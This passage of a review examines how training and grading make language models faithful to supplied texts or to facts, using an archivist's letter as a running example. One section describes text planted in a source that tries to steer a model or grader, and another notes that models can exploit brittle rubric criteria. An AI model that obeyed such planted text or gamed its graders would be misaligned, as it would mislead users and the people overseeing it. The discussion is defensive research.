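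DPO widened the FaithGap in Tulu 3, but it made these models much more willing to follow a false text. Whether DPO trains a model to override a text or follow it therefore depends on the preference pairs.

Training a model to imitate examples had surprisingly little effect here, but it can work. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) used only supervised training, on a few thousand synthetic questions in which the instructions or the supplied passages took priority over the model's knowledge. On questions that told a 7B model to accept changed facts, its F1 score rose from 28.5% to 89.4%.

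DPO on such pairs does not work for every model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) retested the method from Bi and colleagues on newer models. On single-fact questions, the share of exact matches rose from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1 8B but barely changed for Qwen3-8B, from 64.2% to 63.9%. Two other training methods raised Qwen3-8B above 83%, so the model could learn the behaviour.

#### Rewards that punish a correction in a note

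*Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also used passages with false answers, but trained the model with a reward instead of pairs. A response gets a positive reward if it contains the passage's answer and not the original true one, a penalty of the same size if the true answer appears anywhere, and a separate penalty if neither appears.

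This reward would teach a model not to disclose disagreement. If the archivist asked what year the letter gives, the response "1067" would earn the full reward, while "1067, although the battle took place in 1066" would get the full penalty. Bi and colleagues' test has the same flaw, because a response that includes the original answer can't count as faithful. Both teams wanted to discourage models from answering from memory, but a program that only searches for the true answer can't distinguish a response that replaces the document's answer from one that gives that answer and adds a helpful note.

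#### Rewarding what the documents contribute

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, devised a reward that doesn't require false passages. It compares the probability the model gives to its answer with all the documents in the prompt and with the most important one removed:

contribution = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | most important document removed).

The reward is the contribution divided by the square root of the answer's length, or zero if the contribution is below a small threshold. Adjusting for length discourages the model from padding its answers.

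Suppose a model gives 1067 a probability of 0.01 without the archivist's letter and 0.9 with it. The contribution is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability of 1066 falls from 0.9 to 0.05 when the letter is present, its contribution is negative and it gets no reward. But if the letter had given the correct date and raised the probability of 1066 from 0.9 to 0.99, the contribution would be only about 0.1. The reward is therefore largest when a document supports an answer that the model would otherwise consider unlikely.

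Tan and colleagues worried about answers that are "faithfully wrong", so they also tried multiplying this reward by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With the false letter, neither date would then get any reward, because 1067 is incorrect and the letter doesn't support 1066.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning turned on. The fidelity test, PRGB, replaces information with placeholders so the model can't answer from memory.

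| Training | Average of seven tests | PRGB |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 80.3% | 84.5% |
| Reward for correctness | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Reward for the documents' contribution | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Both, multiplied | 84.9% | 88.9% |

The new reward had no advantage on PRGB for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, where it and the correctness reward both led to 76.6%.

The reward for correctness also improved the PRGB score in every setting, probably because the training documents contained the right answers, so reading them carefully was the best way to be correct. This suggests that a correctness reward doesn't by itself teach a model to disregard documents. Such a reward can favor overriding a document only when the document is wrong, and PRGB doesn't test that case because its placeholders don't contradict anything the model knows.

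#### What the training cost

Tan and colleagues report little loss of stored knowledge. Without documents, their model's accuracy stayed roughly stable during training and ended at 27.9%, compared with 29.1% for a released Qwen3 model of the same size. With documents, their model scored 83.8% and the Qwen3 model 72.0%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise a correct answer when it contradicts a false document, which is a drawback for search but not for transcription.

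Bi and colleagues found no harm on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. But the test's questions don't come with a misleading passage, so the result doesn't show whether the trained models have become too likely to follow one.

Other experiments did find drawbacks. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, because scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length.

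*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports a related trade-off in Qwen3 models of several sizes, across health, economics, law and psychology. Including more context in fine-tuning improved accuracy when the test supplied a supporting text, but generally reduced it when the text was missing or contradicted the correct answer. Lower accuracy with a contradicting text is a loss for someone asking a medical question, but someone asking for a summary of that text might want the model to follow it.

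### Learning to ignore a text without a biased grader

In FaithConflict, a gap appeared after supervised tuning, before any preference training, so models may learn to disregard a text even if no one penalizes faithful answers.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how much models relied on a supplied text when it contradicted their knowledge, and how this changed during supervised tuning. They used Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and three general instruction datasets, including an early version of Tulu. Reliance on the text rose at first, as expected, then declined as training continued. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after the decline began, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed it.

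Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the text repeats facts the model has already learned. Suppose the training data includes questions about two letters. One gives the birthplace of the writer's aunt, which the model can get only from the letter. The other correctly says that William landed at Pevensey, which the model can produce from memory. Early in training, the model makes large errors on questions about letters like the first, so the updates direct its attention to the text. Later, by their account, it can reduce its remaining errors on questions about letters like the second by using its memory, and its attention shifts away from the text.

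In this account, all the example answers can be both faithful and correct. The model learns to rely on its memory because training on these examples never penalizes it for doing so. The researchers tried countermeasures based on this analysis, but the gains were limited.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related weakness in all three instruction datasets studied, which contained few examples that depended on text supplied by the user. The researchers marked these examples with a special token during training. The resulting models made better use of supplied text when the token appeared in the prompt.

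#### An apparent contradiction

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, seem to have found the opposite. They tuned two pretrained models on an early Tulu dataset and gave them texts that contradicted what they knew:

| Model | Followed memory: before | Followed memory: after | Followed the text: before | Followed the text: after |
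|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

The two studies may be compatible. Kim and colleagues compared only the start and end of tuning, while Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on the text rose and then declined. A model can lose some of that reliance after the peak and still end with much more than it had at the start. But the results rule out a simple claim that supervised tuning makes models ignore their prompts.

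#### Learning from occasional errors

Kim and colleagues also studied where the preference for memory comes from. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. In some versions of the data, each document described a person twice in different words. When the two descriptions agreed, the models learned to copy from the text and kept doing so even when the text contradicted facts they had learned well in training.

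The researchers then changed some of the details in the first description and left the second one correct. Changing 1% was enough to shift the models towards relying on memory as training went on. Copying from earlier in the document could now be right at most 99% of the time, so a model did better by using its memory once its memory was more reliable than that.

When some people appeared far more often than others, the models used memory for the common ones and the text for the rare ones. This matches FaithConflict, where models changed claims when they had a confident answer.

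Later training could strengthen or weaken the habit of favouring memory over the given text. Kim and colleagues took a model that had learned from consistent documents and trained it for 500 more steps on data with 1 to 10% of the details changed. The model began to favour memory, especially for facts it had learned well. Training on consistent documents had the reverse effect on a model that had learned from inconsistent ones. These were tiny models completing sentences about invented people, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial assistants. But the experiments show that the habit can arise from predicting text, with no reward for correctness.

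### What each explanation accounts for

The explanations based on stored knowledge and supervised examples fit several findings from FaithConflict, since they predict a gap before preference training, almost no gap on contested questions, and larger gaps in larger models, which know more. Kim and colleagues also found a stronger preference for memory in larger Pythia models, which had received no preference training.

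These explanations don't readily account for the growth at DPO, when the gap on facts and mathematics rose by 15 points in both Tulu 3 models even though supervised training had ended. Preference pairs might have the same weakness as supervised examples if most of the documents in them are true, because an answer from memory would then look as good as one from the text. Nobody seems to have tested this.

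Labels that favour true statements would explain the growth more directly, and the Tulu 3 reward model's scores on plain facts support this explanation. Such labels would also explain why the gap on facts and mathematics kept growing during DPO even when the safety data was left out. But no experiment has changed only those labels. The rebuilt pairs changed the labels along with the documents, the tasks and the amount of training.

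The effect of the algorithm is also unresolved. DPO could amplify any tendency the supervised model already has, so that even a slight bias in the preference pairs produces a large gap. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the signal would require training matched models on the same data with different algorithms. No study appears to have done this yet.

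Such an experiment could start from one supervised model and one set of preference pairs. Researchers would train some copies of the model with DPO and others with reinforcement learning from a reward model fitted to the same pairs. They would then repeat both runs after relabelling only the pairs in which a faithful output lost because its source was wrong. If both algorithms widened the gap with the original labels and narrowed it with the new ones, the labels would be responsible. If only DPO widened it, the algorithm would matter too. The researchers would need to report plain errors separately, because the rebuilt pairs halved the overall gap but barely changed summaries of false facts and mathematics.

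## Grading by the standard the task sets

Developers who relabel preference pairs need a standard for deciding which output should win, and no single standard fits both a transcription of the archivist's letter and a question about the battle. Task-conditional grading means choosing the standard based on the request, which may call for fidelity to the source, factual accuracy or both.

A grader that works this way has four jobs, in this order:

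1. Work out from the request which standard applies.
2. Get the matching evidence. Grading a transcription takes the letter, grading an answer about the battle takes reliable history, and grading a proofread draft may take both.
3. Score fidelity separately from disclosure, meaning whether the reader can see where the model disagrees with the source.
4. If the user asked for exact words, compare the words as well as the meaning.

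A factuality grader that checks claims only against the web fails at the second step, even if it recognises a request for a transcription.

### The letter under three requests

Suppose a model can give the letter's date as written, silently change it to 1066, or keep it and add the note "The letter has 1067; the battle took place in 1066." Reasonable marks for each response depend on the request. Proofreading needs two rows because an archivist checking a typed copy and an author about to print a draft want different things.

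| Request | Evidence | 1067 | 1066 | 1067 with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the letter | letter | full marks | none | full marks |
| Proofread a typed copy against the letter | letter | full marks | none | full marks |
| Proofread a draft before printing | draft and history | half | half | full marks |
| When was the battle? | history | none | full marks | full marks |

The half marks are a judgement call. A proofreader who leaves 1067 in the draft has missed an error, and one who silently changes it has fixed the error without giving the author a chance to check.

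The version with the note does well in every row, so it is the safest output when a request is unclear. But a model rewarded for every note would soon annotate sound sentences as well as doubtful ones. The grader should check the notes against the facts and deduct marks for bad ones, such as a note "correcting" the old-style date of Charles I's execution.

Exact comparison can spoil this scheme if the grader applies it to the whole output. Suppose the letter has 100 words. A silent change from 1067 to 1066 is one wrong word, so the word error rate is 1%. A perfect copy with the note scores worse, at 10%, because the note adds ten words that are not in the letter. The grader needs to separate the notes from the transcription before comparing it with the letter. It should also list changes to names, dates and numbers individually, because a low error rate can hide an important change.

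The simplest way to keep a model's answer separate from its disclaimers is to give the model a second field for notes. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models for an extract or a multiple-choice verdict, their judge rarely recorded a separate disclaimer, since neither format has a natural place for one.

### Instructions that forbid honest notes

An apparently easier alternative to building a new grader is to tell the model to stick to the source. Zahraei and colleagues tried this on 15 models, with a prompt to report only what the document stated and add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether it was true. Fidelity to documents the models should disagree with rose by a median of 8.8 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rose from 78.6% to 96.1%.

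However, the prompt made four of the 15 models less faithful and left a fifth unchanged. Gemma-3 12B lost the most on documents about social bias, where its rate of acceptable summaries fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Without the instruction, it had often reported the biased claim and added a separate disclaimer, which is acceptable under the grading scheme. The instruction eliminated those disclaimers, but in many cases the model then produced a failing summary instead of a plain report of the claim.

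The same model improved on plain factual errors, from 78.8% to 86.5%, so the damage was mostly limited to claims it tended to avoid repeating. Training with a grader that penalises all added opinion could have a similar effect, and models might learn to express disagreement less visibly. A better instruction would forbid changes to the reported content and specify where comments may go.

### Recognising what the request asks for

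FLAME, a 2024 method for training models to be more factual, was an early version of the first step. It applied a factuality reward only to prompts that sought facts. This would only partly help the archivist, because turning off the reward for a transcription stops it from penalising 1067 but leaves nothing to favour 1067 over 1066. A request to summarise a letter about Hastings also looks like a request for facts, so a classifier with only two categories might leave the reward on.

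*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studies whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, and faithfulness is one of the six qualities it measures. Its judge prompt comes closer to grading by the standard the task sets. An answer counts as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it draws on outside knowledge when "the task implies that the response must be based on the context", as in summarisation. For other tasks, the model may use its own knowledge.

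This makes grounding depend on the task, but the rule about contradictions still applies to every task. If the archivist pastes in the letter and asks when the battle really took place, the answer 1066 contradicts the context and could fail. The rule needs an exception for questions about the world.

The human annotators in the same study could also mark faithfulness as not applicable if a request didn't require sticking to a text. For correctness, they could say that a request had no definitively correct answer. The printed prompts for the LLM judges include neither option, so a judge has to choose a grade even when the standard doesn't apply.

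People didn't find faithfulness easy to grade either. Three annotators rated each of 5,364 outputs, and all three agreed on faithfulness 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was only 0.15. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every output gets the same grade, as happened here. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat human labels for faithfulness as a settled standard, at least unless the labellers have been trained on cases where the source is wrong.

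Some requests are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "Can you tidy up this letter?" might mean fixing the layout, the spelling or the historical details. When a model can ask the user, a good grader would reward a short question. If the model can't ask, the grader could favour outputs that serve either reading, such as a copy of the letter that marks a doubtful date. Developers could also drop ambiguous prompts from the training data, but that would remove cases from which models might learn caution.

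When a user asks for advice, the model should correct errors in the source. If a patient pastes in a leaflet and asks how many tablets to take, a grader should reward the model for catching a dangerous misprint. If the patient asks for a translation of the leaflet, the model should keep the number as printed, but if it recognises the danger and adds no warning, it should lose marks for not disclosing it. The fidelity standard is the same as for the archivist's letter, but the note matters more here.

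### Rubrics written for each prompt

Developers don't have to sort requests into a few fixed types if they give each prompt its own rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a 2026 overview of these methods, the general form of the reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is the output's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. For the archivist, one criterion could be "gives the date exactly as it appears in the letter".

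Whether a rubric contains that criterion depends on who or what writes it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for questions in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A rubric written this way has the same standard as its reference answer. It will probably require 1067 if the reference transcription keeps that date, but will require 1066 if someone has corrected the reference.

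*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a method that also shows the rubric to the model before it writes. Each prompt has its own rubric, which is used for every response to that prompt. A model could learn from the rubric that the archivist wants errors preserved, but a model trained this way might come to depend on seeing the rubric.

Training with specific criteria can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small Qwen model on 402 prompts with complex instructions. The prompts had an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, and the judging cost about $12. The average score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller.

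The method in *MetaRubric* (2026) seems especially well suited to fidelity. It pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is changed, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, to find out which criteria depend on that fact. An output earns credit for a criterion only if it covers the point and supports it, and a separate check tests whether the response contains the relevant facts. A developer could pair the archivist's letter with a copy that says 1066. A model would then have to read the date to do well on both transcriptions, because a memorised date would be wrong in at least one of them.

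#### Combining the scores

Adding up points can undo the benefit of scoring fidelity and disclosure separately. Suppose a rubric for transcription gives one point for an exact copy, one for flagging apparent errors and one for a clear layout. A neat, exact copy without a note earns two points. So does a neat version that changes the date to 1066 and discloses the change in a note. Both get the same reward, although the archivist would prefer the first.

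*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. In the paper's main comparison, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method. But a criterion that separates typical answers well isn't necessarily the most important. If few training documents contain errors, preserving errors might look like a minor criterion.

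For fidelity tasks, a simpler rule is to compare fidelity first and use disclosure only to rank outputs that are equally faithful. From best to worst, the order would be a copy with an accurate note, a plain copy, an admitted change and a silent change. DPO needs only this order, but developers using reinforcement learning would also have to choose reward values, such as 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.

The survey of rubric methods also warns that models can exploit brittle criteria. If the fidelity criterion only checks whether "1067" appears somewhere, a model can pass by writing 1066 in the transcription and adding a note that the letter has 1067, so the criterion has to apply to the transcribed line.

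### Letting the user choose the standard

Speech recognition has a similar problem, and some of its researchers have made the choice of standard explicit. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repetition and false start, which a clinician studying a speech disorder needs. An intended transcript keeps only what the speaker meant to say, which is usually what someone reading the minutes of a meeting wants.

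Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, used tags to specify which of two kinds of transcript OpenAI's Whisper model should produce. They trained the model on the same recordings with both kinds of transcript, each marked with its tag.

They also trained models on different mixtures of the two kinds, with and without tags. Without tags, models trained on between 15% and 85% verbatim transcripts were unpredictable about whether they wrote down hesitations or dropped them, and users could not choose. With tags, the F1 score for detecting hesitations and similar events stayed around 80% at every mixture, while the untagged model scored 2% at 10% verbatim data.

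Preference data might confuse a model in the same way if it rewards fidelity in some pairs and correctness in others without making clear which standard applies. The speech experiment suggests that developers can train a model on both standards together if it can tell which one to use.

In another test, training only the numerical representations of the tags, on English recordings, raised the F1 score on German speech from 10% to 79%. The model already had most of the ability it needed but lacked a signal for when to use it.

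The choice of reference transcript also affects test scores. On TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, Whisper's word error rate was 5.7% with one kind of reference and 7.3% with the other, although Whisper missed the same share of the speaker's content in both cases. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of the reported error to differences in style. They recommend comparing verbatim output with verbatim references and intended output with intended references.

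If a speaker wrongly says that the battle took place in 1067, both kinds of transcript should keep the date. The modes differ only if the speaker says "in 1067, no, 1066", where an intended transcript would drop the first date. A system for the archivist would need a separate setting that controls whether the model may correct the content.

#### One question, two right answers

In *When Context Misleads* (August 2026), Jin, Yang and Chen tested such a switch for question answering. (They are not the team behind *RAG-RewardBench*.) They gave models the same questions and passages in two modes. In strict mode, they prompted the model to answer strictly from the passage. In truth mode, they warned it that the passage might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer.

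The scoring was a simple form of task-conditional grading. When a passage was false, the answer it gave counted as right in strict mode, and the true answer counted as right in truth mode.

The researchers also built a method, intent-guided decoding, that changes how a model chooses its words without any retraining. At each step, it compares the model's probabilities for the next word under three kinds of prompt: the user's full prompt, a prompt to follow the passage, and prompts that leave the passage out so that the model has to answer from memory. It combines them as

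p(final) ∝ p(user) × [p(passage) / p(memory)]^λ.

A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage, and a negative one pushes it towards memory. Suppose 1066 and 1067 are equally likely under the user's full prompt, while 1067 has a probability of 0.9 under the passage-following prompt and 0.1 from memory. The final probability of 1067 is then 0.9 at λ = 0.5 and 0.1 at λ = −0.5.

The method sets λ from how much the passage and memory disagree, how confident and reliable each seems, and which mode the user chose. The prior probability of trusting the passage is 90% in strict mode and 30% in truth mode. In some cases where the remembered answer is much more likely, the method skips this calculation and uses that answer.

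The table shows average accuracy on three collections of 500 questions with false passages. The ordinary models received the same prompts as those using the new method.

| Model | Truth mode: ordinary | Truth mode: intent-guided | Strict mode: ordinary | Strict mode: intent-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 65.7% | 81.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0% | 73.9% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
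| Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 58.8% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.4% | 42.6% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 32.5% | 56.9% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The method improved accuracy in both modes for every model, so a model can follow a source more closely on request without becoming worse at giving the truth. The gains came partly from the mode's influence on λ. Without it, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by 10.6 points in truth mode and 6.7 in strict mode. But on three other collections, where the passages were right, the method lowered truth-mode accuracy by between 0.6 and 7.2 points.

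These tests are easier than the archivist's problem in that the prompt states the standard outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a word like "transcribe". The answers are also short, and disclosing a conflict earns no separate mark.

#### Text planted in the source

The ordinary models did badly in truth mode because they relied too heavily on the passages. Averaged over all five, 57.9% of their answers followed the false passage despite the warning. This is the opposite of silent override, and it is a risk for graders too. If a judge is trained to defer to its context, anyone who can put text there could steer it.

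When a grader uses a search tool to check answers about the world, an attacker could plant false pages for the tool to find, so the grader should weigh several sources rather than treat the retrieved text as an answer key. In a fidelity task, the source has to be the answer key, but only for what the source says. Suppose the letter includes the line "Whoever copies this should change 1067 to 1066." A faithful transcription includes that line and keeps 1067. The grader should take the standard from the user's request and treat everything in the letter as text to be reproduced, including sentences that look like instructions.

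### An acceptance test for graders

Before using a grader for training, developers could test whether it gives equal scores for equal fidelity. The test needs pairs of sources that differ only in whether a claim is true, and the same outputs for each. One version of the letter would say 1066 and the other 1067, which gives four combinations:

| Letter | Output | Score for "transcribe" | Score for "when was the battle?" |
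|---|---|---|---|
| 1066 | 1066 | high | high |
| 1066 | 1067 | low | low |
| 1067 | 1066 | low | high |
| 1067 | 1067 | high | low |

A grader that checks only for truth scores both requests correctly in the first two rows but scores transcription incorrectly in the last two.

The main measure for a fidelity task would be

bias = (average score for copies of true sources) − (average score for copies of false sources).

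This bias should be close to zero. But a grader that gives every output full marks also has zero bias, so the grader being tested must also score the faithful copies well above the altered ones for both kinds of source. The question about the battle is a control, because a grader that passes the transcription task by ignoring truth altogether will fail on that question.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, show the value of scoring matched items together, although they tested models rather than graders. They asked 39 models the same questions twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with a text that didn't, where the model should have said it didn't know. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B declined to answer only 2.1% of the questions its text could answer, which looks excellent on its own, but it also answered 56.6% of the questions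 its text couldn't. It made the right choice in both cases for only 41.7% of the pairs.

If a grader only passes or fails outputs, developers can use McNemar's test, which Zahraei and colleagues used to compare models' summaries of true and false documents. Let b be the number of pairs in which the grader passes only the copy of the true source, and c the number in which it passes only the copy of the false one. The test statistic is

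(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance at the usual 5% level. The smallest gap among their 22 models came from 70 pairs against 35, out of 940, which gives 11.0. With only 100 pairs, a split of 10 against 2 gives 4.1, which is barely significant. A small test could therefore miss a bias that would matter over thousands of training examples.

Developers should report results separately for transcription, quotation, translation, summary and extraction, because a grader might grade exact copying well but summaries badly. They should also report each topic separately, since a combined figure can hide a reversal like the one the Tulu 3 reward model showed on plain facts. Testing with sources that use invented names would help show whether a grader gives low scores because it rates the content as false or because the content is unfamiliar.

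The test should include copies with accurate notes, which ought to score at least as high as plain copies unless the user has forbidden additions. It should also include sources with planted instructions. If a grader fails, rewording its prompt may help, but the experiments with swapped answer keys suggest that developers should rerun the whole test rather than assume the new wording worked. No one appears to have published results from such a test.

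### The case for grading everything by truth

Grading every task by whether the output is true is simpler than changing the standard to fit the task, and it doesn't require guessing what the user wanted. Most people asking about a document probably care whether its claims are true. A false statement can also spread when someone copies it from a faithful summary without citing the source.

Choosing the standard from the request is also risky, because a grader that mistakes a question for a request to report will reward a falsehood if the document is wrong. Penalising a faithful copy also does harm only in that case. Suppose a third of the requests that come with a document ask for a faithful report, and documents are equally likely to be wrong whatever the request. A grader that always checks for truth then applies the wrong standard to 33% of requests. One that misreads 5% of requests does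 less harm overall, unless its mistakes are on average nearly seven times as harmful. They might be, if they mostly concern medical advice. That is a good reason to grade for truth when someone may act on the answer, but it doesn't justify marking down an accurate transcription.

Silent correction can also help falsehoods spread. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise its waiting-room leaflets to find out whether any contain bad advice. If the model corrects the advice in its summaries, the hospital won't know which leaflets to remove. A faithful summary with a warning exposes the problem. If a developer doesn't want a model to repeat certain claims, the model can refuse openly, which at least tells the user that something is missing. A separate safety rule can govern those refusals. Scoring a faithful copy as inaccurate would confuse the decision about which claims a model may repeat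 with a mistake in copying.

A defender of the single standard could reply that a good grader of truth would accept 1067 in a transcription, because it is true that the letter gives that date. This is fair, and it removes most of the disagreement in principle. But to do so, the grader would have to read both the request and the letter, so it would need the same evidence as a task-conditional grader and would give the same marks.
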